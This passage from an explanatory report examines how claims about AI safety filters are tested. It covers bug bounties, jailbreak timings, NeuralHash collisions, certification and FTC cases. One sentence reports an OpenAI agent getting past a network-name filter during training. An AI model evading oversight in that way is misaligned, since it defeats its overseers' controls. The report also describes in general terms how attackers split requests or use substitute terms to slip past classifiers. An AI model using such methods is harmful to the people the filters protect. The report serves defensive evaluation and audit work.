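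A few well-known leaks can't show how long a typical filter's design stays secret, and none of these experiments measured that. But the bank has little control over whether a former employee of the vendor talks, and it may never find out if one does. It is safer to rely on a replaceable secret, as Kerckhoffs recommended for ciphers. The bank can change a leaked key in minutes, but it may need a new product if the design leaks.

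An attacker's knowledge and budget are also separate assumptions. The bank can reasonably test the filter against an attacker who knows the design but has only £1,000 and one account, then repeat the test with one who doesn't know the design. If the filter does well only against the second attacker, its protection depends on secrecy, and the bank can decide whether to accept that.

### What a report of an attack should include

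A success rate means little unless the report describes what the attacker knew. It should state whether the attacker knew the filter's design, had its rules or weights, and saw its scores, its verdicts or only the chatbot's replies. It should also name any model used to carry out the attack, since a newer one might need fewer attempts.

The report should give the number of queries alongside the result, both for each goal and in total. A median over successful attacks isn't enough, because it leaves out the goals that the attacker never reached. If several attackers took part, the report should give both pooled and individual results.

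Cost is a separate entry because queries differ widely in price. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 developing a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini model, although some of their attacks took thousands of queries. Fifty attempts by a skilled person could cost more. Testers should include working time and computing in the entry, and state whether the figure covers failed approaches.

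The tester should fix the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise a vendor can stop while the result still looks good, as Deep and colleagues could have done after 25 rounds. A rival could continue until an attack gets through, then report only that success.

Finally, the report needs the false positive rate, measured with the same threshold and rules as the attack test. Otherwise, a vendor could use a very strict setting for the attack test and a lenient one for the test on harmless messages. Shi and colleagues reported this rate for a filter that blocks unusual-looking text. They set it to block 1% of harmless texts, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

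An invented report on the bank's filter might contain these entries:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Version | Filter 2.3, rule file 41 |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows that the filter uses keyword rules; has not seen the file; receives only the chatbot's replies |
| Queries | Up to 500 messages for each of 20 goals; 9,232 messages in total |
| Cost | One tester for ten working days, £6,000, including failed approaches |
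| Stopping rule | First success on a goal or 500 messages, fixed before the test |
| Success | 3 of 20 goals, after 40, 212 and 480 messages; 0.03% of all messages |
| False positive rate | 4 of 1,000 harmless customer messages, or 0.4%, with the same rules |

The bank claimed that this tester would reach none of the 20 goals, so the result refutes the claim. If the test had stopped after 30 messages per goal, the tester would have reached none of them.

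## Red-teaming by people and failures in use

The invented test report above described one tester with ten days and £6,000. Companies that run large chatbots often invite hundreds of outsiders to attack a working filter and pay those who succeed. These schemes, called bug bounties, have long been common in software security. They collect far more ideas than one tester could have, but the results depend heavily on what the company counts as a break and on who takes part.

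### Who takes part and what counts as a break

The best-documented bounties are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic has a language model write many examples of each kind and trains the classifiers on them. The list mainly forbids help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

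*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty, which lasted two months. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The testers knew the system's architecture and tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered.

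The top prize was for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden requests in a subject. An ordinary bypass may work for only one request. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need many correct answers to carry out a long technical process. In an illustrative model, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. The chance of getting answers for all the steps in a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, if the steps are independent and the attacker can't find the missing answers elsewhere.

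The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. For many filters he is clearly right. The bank's filter has failed if one customer sees another's balance, even if the same trick works on nothing else. "No universal jailbreak found" is therefore a much weaker claim than "no jailbreak found", and a buyer could easily confuse them.

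OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the program's questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four points: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it works for (its scope), how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. For scope, a jailbreak gets 0 if it works for only one specific action and 3 if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign.

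### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Testers in the first bounty submitted 113 reports. At the half-detail standard, none had answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six. At the stricter standard of as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, none had answers to more than five. Anthropic paid out $95,000, so testers did get some forbidden information. Sharma and colleagues argue that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because testers had learned to satisfy the grader with very long answers or harmless-sounding versions of the questions.

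One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a fault in the server software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a break of the classifiers, which is fair if the question is how well they classify. But a bank that had bought the whole system would have to count it as a failure, because the text still reached the user.

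The bigger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It needed 23.7% more computing than an unguarded model. In automated tests, it let through 4.4% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the model alone. The two-month bounty had tested only the prototype, so its result doesn't apply to this version.

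In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced cash prizes only on the third day, so the money, the accumulated practice or both may explain the late successes.

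The participant total seems to leave out everyone who tried the first question and failed, because a chart in the same post shows 339 people passing it.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. The grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have fixed a weakness or investigated an account with many refusals. However, a real attacker isn't limited to a week.

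### What changed by 2026

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on the original design, which used one classifier for questions and another for answers. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions at the half-detail standard. They estimated that this took an average of 27 hours.

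Attackers had got past filters that checked questions and answers separately. Some split a request into parts that looked harmless, and others got the model to answer in substitute terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. The new design uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Glukhov and colleagues had said that their theorem about disguised outputs didn't cover filters of this kind.

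Such attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a multiple-choice science test, the model's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so an attacker using the second method would get past the filter but receive answers of little value.

Reading both sides of every exchange with a fairly large classifier took a lot of compute, so Anthropic added a smaller first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 3 units of compute per exchange, checking 100 exchanges takes 130 units (100 for the first stage and 30 for the second) instead of 300. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which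 multiplies numbers the guarded model has already computed by learned weights and adds them up, so it needs almost no extra compute.

The table compares the versions and shows the computing power each one uses relative to the first row. A break is serious if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions at the half-detail standard.

| Version | Attempts by testers | Serious breaks | Breaks that answered all eight questions | Live requests refused | Computing cost |
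|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final version's extra computing at about 1%, down from 23.7% in 2025. The 1% figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, although the tested system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5.

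How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from 0.38%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refused conversations in a small sample, whereas the 0.05% is the share of all live requests that the new system flagged during a month. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of live requests, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate versions refused even fewer. Still, 0.05% is a good result, because even if every flagged request was harmless, the filter would wrongly stop only about 500 requests in a million.

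The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table, because it rests on a single break. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious breaks on average, but there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the two-stage version's rate, there would be one or none about half the time. So the test doesn't establish that adding the probe made the system more robust, though it does suggest that the system didn't become much less robust when the cost of running it fell.

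Conditions also changed between the tests, and the versions guarded different Claude models. For the last two, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones to practise on. The higher reward and practice questions probably helped the attackers, which counts in favour of the newer versions.

The entry "None in the bounty" for the two-stage version means that none of the bounty's 569,000 recorded attempts produced a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

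### Why the time to a break tells more than "no break found"

When nobody breaks a filter, testers can apply the 3/n rule to people instead of messages to estimate roughly the largest share of similar people who might still break it. None of the 183 active testers in the first bounty found a universal jailbreak of the classifiers, but up to about 1.6% of similar people might still find one if they tried equally hard.

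Measuring how long a safeguard takes to break is more useful than recording only that it can be broken, because testers can convert the time into a cost for the attacker and compare it between versions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers two years of testing, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. That finding alone would hide the progress some companies had made. AISI also compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts took 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. They took more than seven hours to break the second system's safeguards and had to develop a new attack.

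At £100 an hour, the first break would cost about £17 and the second £700. That is roughly a fortyfold improvement, though £700 won't deter a well-funded group. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Each figure is a single measurement, so luck may account for part of the difference.

Progress has been uneven. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that attacks on subjects other than biology were often much easier. More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks and found almost no relationship (the scores explained about 10% of the variation).

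In a more recent test, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and perhaps nobody outside OpenAI knows how long a jailbreak would take now.

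An attacker's effort can also be measured in money instead of hours, which makes sense when programs do much of the work. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but didn't manage to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the comparison independently, but had previously red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

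Like a median number of attempts, the average time to break a filter leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose ten people each spend up to 40 hours on a filter and only one breaks it, after 27 hours. The average time to break it is 27 hours, but the group spent 387 hours in total. The 27-hour figure is relevant to an attacker who hires a proven expert, and the 387-hour figure to one who hires somebody at random.

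For the same reason, the 30 hours taken to find the only serious break of Anthropic's final version isn't very informative. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the longest minimum time for any version, but the earliest of 13 breaks in one filter will usually come sooner than the only break in another, even if the two filters are equally strong.

### Skill, pay and tools

The hours needed to break a filter depend as much on the attackers as on the filter. AISI's experts attack AI systems professionally, while bounty participants include both professionals and newcomers. Prior knowledge also matters. The 10-minute break was that quick only because somebody had already published the weakness.

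Pay affects who takes part and when they stop. Anthropic's first bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the public challenge about $15. A skilled security consultant can earn far more, so some of the best attackers probably stayed away, though others may have taken part for the prize or because they enjoyed the difficulty. Sharma and colleagues also warn that testers earned their reward once they got answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, and might have found stronger attacks if they had had a reason to continue.

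OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a "universal" prompt, meaning one that answered five biology questions in a new chat without triggering the company's moderation. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), published in July, turned this into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. OpenAI didn't say how many people took part, how many hours they spent or whether anyone succeeded. It may have raised the reward because nobody had won it, or because it wanted better attackers for a stronger model. The 2025 programme had ten questions, so the meaning of "universal" has changed between bounties.

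Tools can make the work much faster. Some testers in Anthropic's first bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks. In the test of the final version, testers made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds, which suggests that some used scripts to send messages. An hour of scripted testing is hard to compare with an hour of typing by hand.

AI assistance will probably keep reducing the time needed to break a filter, even if the filter stays the same. If a person needed 30 hours with last year's tools and a new model does two-thirds of the work, the same break takes that person 10 hours. A result in hours therefore needs an expiry date, like the other claims in the bank's table. The bank could repeat the test whenever a much better model becomes available to attackers.

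### Apple's NeuralHash

Outsiders also test filters uninvited. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would use NeuralHash, a neural network that turns each picture into a 96-bit code, and compare the code with a list made from images that child-safety organisations had already identified. An ordinary hash changes completely if one byte of a file changes, but Apple designed NeuralHash to give the same code after someone resized or slightly cropped a picture.

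NeuralHash resembled the filters that vendors call deterministic, although it didn't guard an AI model. A fixed function computed a code, and an exact comparison determined whether the code matched.

Apple's unusually specific threat model, *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021), mostly covers risks to innocent users and misuse of the list. To make it harder for a government to add other pictures, Apple would use only entries that organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied. The system would flag an account to Apple only after about 30 matches, and Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be below one in a trillion.

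For that promise, Apple cautiously assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, although it had found only three false matches in 100 million harmless pictures. At the assumed rate, a person with a million harmless photos would have one false match on average. If false matches occurred independently, the chance of 30 or more would be around one in 10^33.

Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had extracted a version of NeuralHash that was already on Apple devices. Researchers could then study it privately, as they can with a guard model whose weights are public. Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel, soon produced a meaningless grey image with the same code as a photo of a dog. Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow searched ImageNet, a public collection of more than 1.4 million pictures, for accidental matches and found two pairs. The collection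 contains about a trillion possible pairs, so his result supports Apple's claim that accidental matches were rare.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues then showed in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022) that they could make a harmless picture match a chosen code, and could change a picture's code with alterations a person would barely notice.

The first kind of error undermines the one-in-10^33 calculation, because forged matches aren't independent accidents. Someone who can forge one match can probably forge 30. Apple had anticipated this, and its threat model included a second, secret matching function on its servers and human review before any report. Apple also said the extracted version wasn't final. The outside researchers couldn't test the whole system, so they didn't refute the claim about wrongly flagged accounts.

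Evasion was a more serious weakness for the system's purpose. An altered picture that no longer matches the list never reaches the second function or the human reviewer. Apple's threat model included no comparable figure for the share of listed images the system would catch. Readers who remembered only "one in a trillion" could easily have mistaken a claim about false positives for a claim about the whole filter.

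The codes were not fully deterministic. Ygvar noted that different devices could produce codes a few bits apart for the same picture because of rounding in floating-point arithmetic. A one-bit difference is enough to prevent an exact match.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Much of the public criticism was about privacy and possible government misuse, so these decisions can't be attributed to the technical findings alone. The system never launched, so there's no record of how often people would have evaded it in practice.

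### Bypasses that nobody counts

Failures in use occasionally become public. The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got past a filter on network names during training.

A report like this can't give a failure rate unless the company also says how many times people tried to bypass the filter. Ten known bypasses in a year would be 0.1% of 10,000 attempts but 0.0001% of 10 million. Few companies publish the number of attempts, and they may not know it, since filters don't flag the attacks they miss.

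The number of bypasses is also uncertain. An attacker who finds one has a good reason not to report it, particularly if it is worth more than the bounty. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invites people to report universal jailbreaks for biological threats that they find on public forums, which should catch some that attackers share but won't catch one that a single person uses privately. Reported bypasses may also stay hidden from buyers, because OpenAI's bounty terms put all prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

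Bounty participants volunteer, so their success rate can't be treated as the rate among real attackers. They may be more skilled than a typical attacker but less skilled or less patient than the most dangerous ones. Anthropic also selected its first testers partly for their ethical judgement, which is sensible when the questions concern weapons but excludes the people the filter is meant to stop.

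A company that improves its monitoring will usually discover more bypasses, so its filter may seem to be getting worse even if only the monitoring has changed. The bank could estimate how many bypasses its monitoring misses by having testers carry out 50 known ones without telling the staff who review the logs. If the staff noticed five of these and also found ten real bypasses over the same period, there might have been around 100 real ones in total. The estimate would be too low if real attackers were harder to detect than the testers.

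## Independent audit, certification and the law on claims

A filter's maker usually knows about more failures than its customers do, because it has the logs, the bug reports and the results of tests it chose not to publish. In an independent audit, a party that neither built the system nor gains from a favourable result examines a claim about it. An audit can reveal some of this information.

### What an auditor adds to the maker's tests

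The auditor chooses the tests, which matters even if every number the maker publishes is true, because the maker can choose which results to publish. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of forbidden messages and its maker tests it on ten sets of 300. Each set has about a 5% chance of producing no failures, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one set will produce none. The maker can then publish only that set and truthfully report no errors in 300 messages. An auditor who draws one new set of 300 has only about a 5% chance of getting the same result.

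The auditor can also pick more relevant messages, such as real customers' questions instead of the statements about demographic groups that Rapidflare used.

Another advantage is access to the code and logs. Without it, an auditor can only send messages and read the replies, as any customer can. This is often enough to disprove a claim, since a forbidden message that gets through is a failure whatever the code looks like, but it is much less useful for confirming one. Suppose the filter's server overloads twice a month and lets every message through for ten minutes each time. An auditor who sent 300 forbidden messages at random times during the month would have only about a 13% chance of hitting one of these periods. An auditor who could read the code might find the setting that lets messages through in a few minutes, and could see from the logs how often it had taken effect.

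Some weaknesses don't appear in the code or the logs. For example, support staff may routinely switch the filter off when an important customer complains about false positives. An auditor can discover this by interviewing the staff, and should compare their answers with the login records.

Reading the files helps less with a trained classifier, but the auditor can use its weights to run a tailored attack, like the one that defeated Llama-Guard-4-12B.

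An auditor with no stake in the result can also report a failure without losing a sale. The bank's own security team may have a stake even though it didn't build the filter, because a bad result would be embarrassing if the team had recommended the purchase.

### An audit of the bank's filter

The auditor first fixes the version to be tested by copying the program, the rule file and the settings from the bank's live server and recording their hashes. A copy supplied by the maker might be slightly different. The maker agrees not to change anything until the audit ends. If it has to repair an urgent flaw, the auditor notes the change and repeats the affected tests.

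The auditor should read the threat model next, before testing, because it determines what counts as a failure. The auditor can report a mismatch between the threat model and the advertisement without running any tests. For example, if the maker advertises the filter as "tamper-proof" but its threat model leaves out the bank's employees, the claim is too broad.

The auditor then traces one request through the code from the chat window to the model, to find routes around the filter and see what happens after an error. The auditor also checks the logs to see whether staff follow their own procedures. Suppose the bank changed its filter rules 400 times last year and each change needed a second person's approval. If the auditor checks 60 random changes and finds an approval for each, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of unapproved changes, so up to about 20 of the 400 may still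 have lacked approval.

The auditor then repeats the maker's tests, first with the same messages. If the results differ, the maker may have tested another version or used other settings. Next, the auditor draws new messages from the same population, since a filter that does well only on the old ones has probably been tuned to them. The auditor should also run the repetition and tamper tests at this stage, including on the backup servers.

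The attack comes last because by then the auditor knows where the filter is likely to be weak. The budget and stopping rule should already be in writing. The auditor should also retry every bypass in the maker's bug reports, including those the maker believes it has fixed.

The final report should give the scope, the failures and an expiry date, as in the bank's table of testable claims. Under scope, it should list what the auditor didn't test, since readers will otherwise assume that the auditor approved anything the report doesn't mention. The report should still include failures that the maker repaired during the audit, and record whether the auditor tested the repairs.

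### Procedure audits, product certificates and security tests

Vendors use the word "audited" for several kinds of examination. In an audit of procedures, an auditor checks whether a company follows its own written rules, such as those on who may approve an update. SOC 2 reports, which accountants write about service companies, come from audits of this kind. So do certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A product certificate states that one version of a product meets a published standard. In a security test, skilled people try to make the product fail.

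| Claim | Audit of procedures | Product certificate | Security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deterministic" | Can confirm that staff control versions and keep test records | Good support if the standard includes repetition tests under varying load | Little support, since attackers rarely repeat a message under controlled conditions |
| "Tamper-resistant" | Partial support, from access rights and approvals | Good support against the grade of attacker in the standard | Good support against attackers with the testers' skill, time and access |
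| "Hard to evade" | Almost no support | Some support if the standard requires adaptive attacks | The best support available, but only for the attackers and budget in the test |

A company could have perfect procedures for approving changes to its keyword list and still sell a filter that misses a question it was meant to block, such as what the chief executive earns. A buyer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 badge next to the words "impossible to bypass" should also ask for the attack test results.

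### How the Common Criteria grade an attack

Makers of ordinary security products have had a common way of grading resistance to attack for decades, the Common Criteria. This international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) covers the certification of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The maker writes a "security target" naming the product version, the threats it should withstand and the assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory then examines the product, usually at the maker's expense, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work.

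The vulnerability assessment is the part most relevant to filters, and it has five levels. At the lowest, the laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses and tries them. At the second, it also studies the design documents, and from the third level up it gets the source code or its equivalent. The required resistance also rises, and at the fifth level the product must withstand attackers with "high" attack potential.

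The laboratory measures attack potential by giving points for what a successful attack requires. The table shows some of the point values in version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation manual.

| What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to one day 0, one week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
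| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

A product fails at every level if any attack that works in its stated operating environment scores 9 points or fewer. Resistance to "basic" attackers requires every such attack to score at least 10 points, and resistance to "high" attackers requires at least 25.

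The invented attack on the bank's filter took one tester at most two weeks (2 points). The tester was proficient (3), knew only what the maker had published (0), had to open an account (1) and used an ordinary computer (0). The total is 6, so the filter would fail even the lowest level.

A rough score for a real case is also low. The AI Security Institute broke one system's biological safeguards in seven hours with only ordinary access. A break that takes less than a day scores 0 points for time. Adding 6 to 8 points for expertise and none for the other factors gives a total below 10. The institute broke an earlier system in ten minutes, which would also score 0 for time, so the scale would not show the later system's improvement. For the total to reach 10, the break would have to take an expert more than two weeks.

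This is partly because the scale wasn't designed for language models. But it is a useful check on advertisements that call a product "secure", and it shows how a standard can require a maker to specify an attacker. Filter makers could keep the scoring method and also report the hours. A standard for filters would also have to define forbidden content, which is much harder than specifying that nobody can read the key on a smart card.

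### The rules in late 2026

Few of the new laws on AI audits apply to companies that sell only filters. The strictest is Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires large developers to have an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. A developer qualifies if it uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and its group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

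Guard models are usually far below that limit. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the limit. A vendor of guard models therefore has no duties under the Act unless it also builds a much larger model.

The auditor has to check whether the developer wrote, published and followed a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The framework has to cover how the developer uses third parties to assess its safeguards and how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes.

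The audit mainly checks procedures. If a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders attack its weapons filter every year, the auditor can check that the attack took place, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat it. A developer that promises less may find the audit easier to pass.

The auditor has fairly strong access rights and can see everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's officials also get the redacted version. A separate clause forbids developers of such models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable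 and made in good faith. Advertising that a weapons filter "blocks everything" could plausibly break this rule.

California and New York have similar transparency laws for large developers, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California has chosen to regulate auditors instead. SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Hiring one is voluntary. A filter vendor could do so, but the law states that the designation criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system.

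According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell "covered" audits. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI product needs to comply with state law. An attack test that a vendor orders for its marketing would probably not count, so an unregistered firm could still sell one.

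Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven co-authors also examine California's transparency law in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They describe the law as relying on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check that evidence. They call the law a "critical first step" but want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. This seems right, because disclosure helps only if somebody has the skill to test what a company discloses.

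The EU's AI Act contains the rules closest to the claims filter makers advertise. Article 15 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to give it appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state its accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against inputs designed to cause mistakes. High-risk uses include credit scoring and marking exams. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had moved these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

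Article 15 would apply to a bank that uses AI to assess loans, but probably not to a chatbot that only answers questions about accounts. The filter itself may fall outside the Act. The Act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a plain keyword filter is probably not legally an "AI system". If the filter is part of a high-risk system, Article 25 requires its vendor to agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get. Suppliers of free open-source components, which probably include Microsoft's toolkit, are exempt. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so a declaration of conformity doesn't necessarily mean that an outsider tested the system.

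The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is narrower still. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and it places no obligation on a company that sells only filters.

| Rule | Who has the duties | Effect on a company that sells only filters |
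|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of very large models; audits only above $500 million in revenue | None |
| California SB 813 | A state agency and the auditors it designates | May hire a designated auditor |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who sell covered audits | Must use a registered auditor if it needs a covered audit |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Direct if the filter is itself a high-risk AI system; otherwise mostly through contracts |
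| White House accord | Six companies that signed voluntarily | None |

### How the FTC challenges unsupported claims

Advertising law applies much more directly to filter vendors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any company under its authority whose claims are false, misleading or unsupported. The rule against unsupported claims is particularly important for filters because the FTC doesn't have to find a bypass if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim.

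Evolv sells AI security scanners, mostly to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners could detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of all pupils without weapons set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would stop about 500 of them every morning. Evolv agreed to an order that bans misleading claims about detection, false alarms and test results, and lets certain schools cancel their contracts.

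IntelliVision claimed that its face-recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. The FTC found that the company lacked evidence for either claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). The company also advertised that it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the real number was about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

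IntelliVision claimed that its software could detect spoofing, in which somebody fools the camera, for instance with a photograph. Of the company's claims, this is the most like a filter vendor's, and the FTC alleged that IntelliVision didn't have adequate support for it either. The FTC's final order of January 2025 allows the company to make claims about accuracy, bias or spoofing only if it has "competent and reliable testing" to back them.

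Workado sold a detector for AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that the company had no reliable evidence for the figure. The underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing texts. It was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text. The proposed order allowed claims about effectiveness only with evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and required Workado to post a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim. The FTC approved the final order in August 2025.

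An FTC official said that the detector "did no better than a coin toss", but the published figure of 53% doesn't quite establish this. The figure may be the share of AI-generated texts that the detector caught. If so, and if the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of human texts, it would be much better than chance. Either way, the figure contradicts the claim of 98% accuracy across all kinds of text.

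**NGL Labs** is the closest of these cases to a safety filter, though its filter checked messages between people. NGL ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers and advertised "world class AI content moderation". In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that the company had falsely claimed to filter out cyberbullying, while users complained that it was rampant. NGL and two of its founders agreed to pay $5 million, stop offering the app to under-18s and not misrepresent what any AI technology can do, including whether it can filter out cyberbullying. The payment also settled charges about fake messages, subscriptions and children's data, so we can't tell how much of it was for the filtering claim.

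All four companies settled, so no court decided how much evidence would have been enough. CyberScoop reported that Workado didn't formally acknowledge wrongdoing. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about both testing and training.

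The cases still suggest that a careful filter vendor should have evidence before it publishes a claim, and that the test should match the intended use. Workado's detector failed on the second point. A vendor that claims "100% effective" based on 940 off-topic queries is taking a similar risk. Evolv's buyers were schools and other organisations, so a vendor can't safely assume that only claims to consumers matter. But the FTC usually acts after the harm. Its complaint against Evolv came two years after the stabbing, whereas an audit could have exposed the problem before a school signed a contract.

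### Objections to audits and the replies

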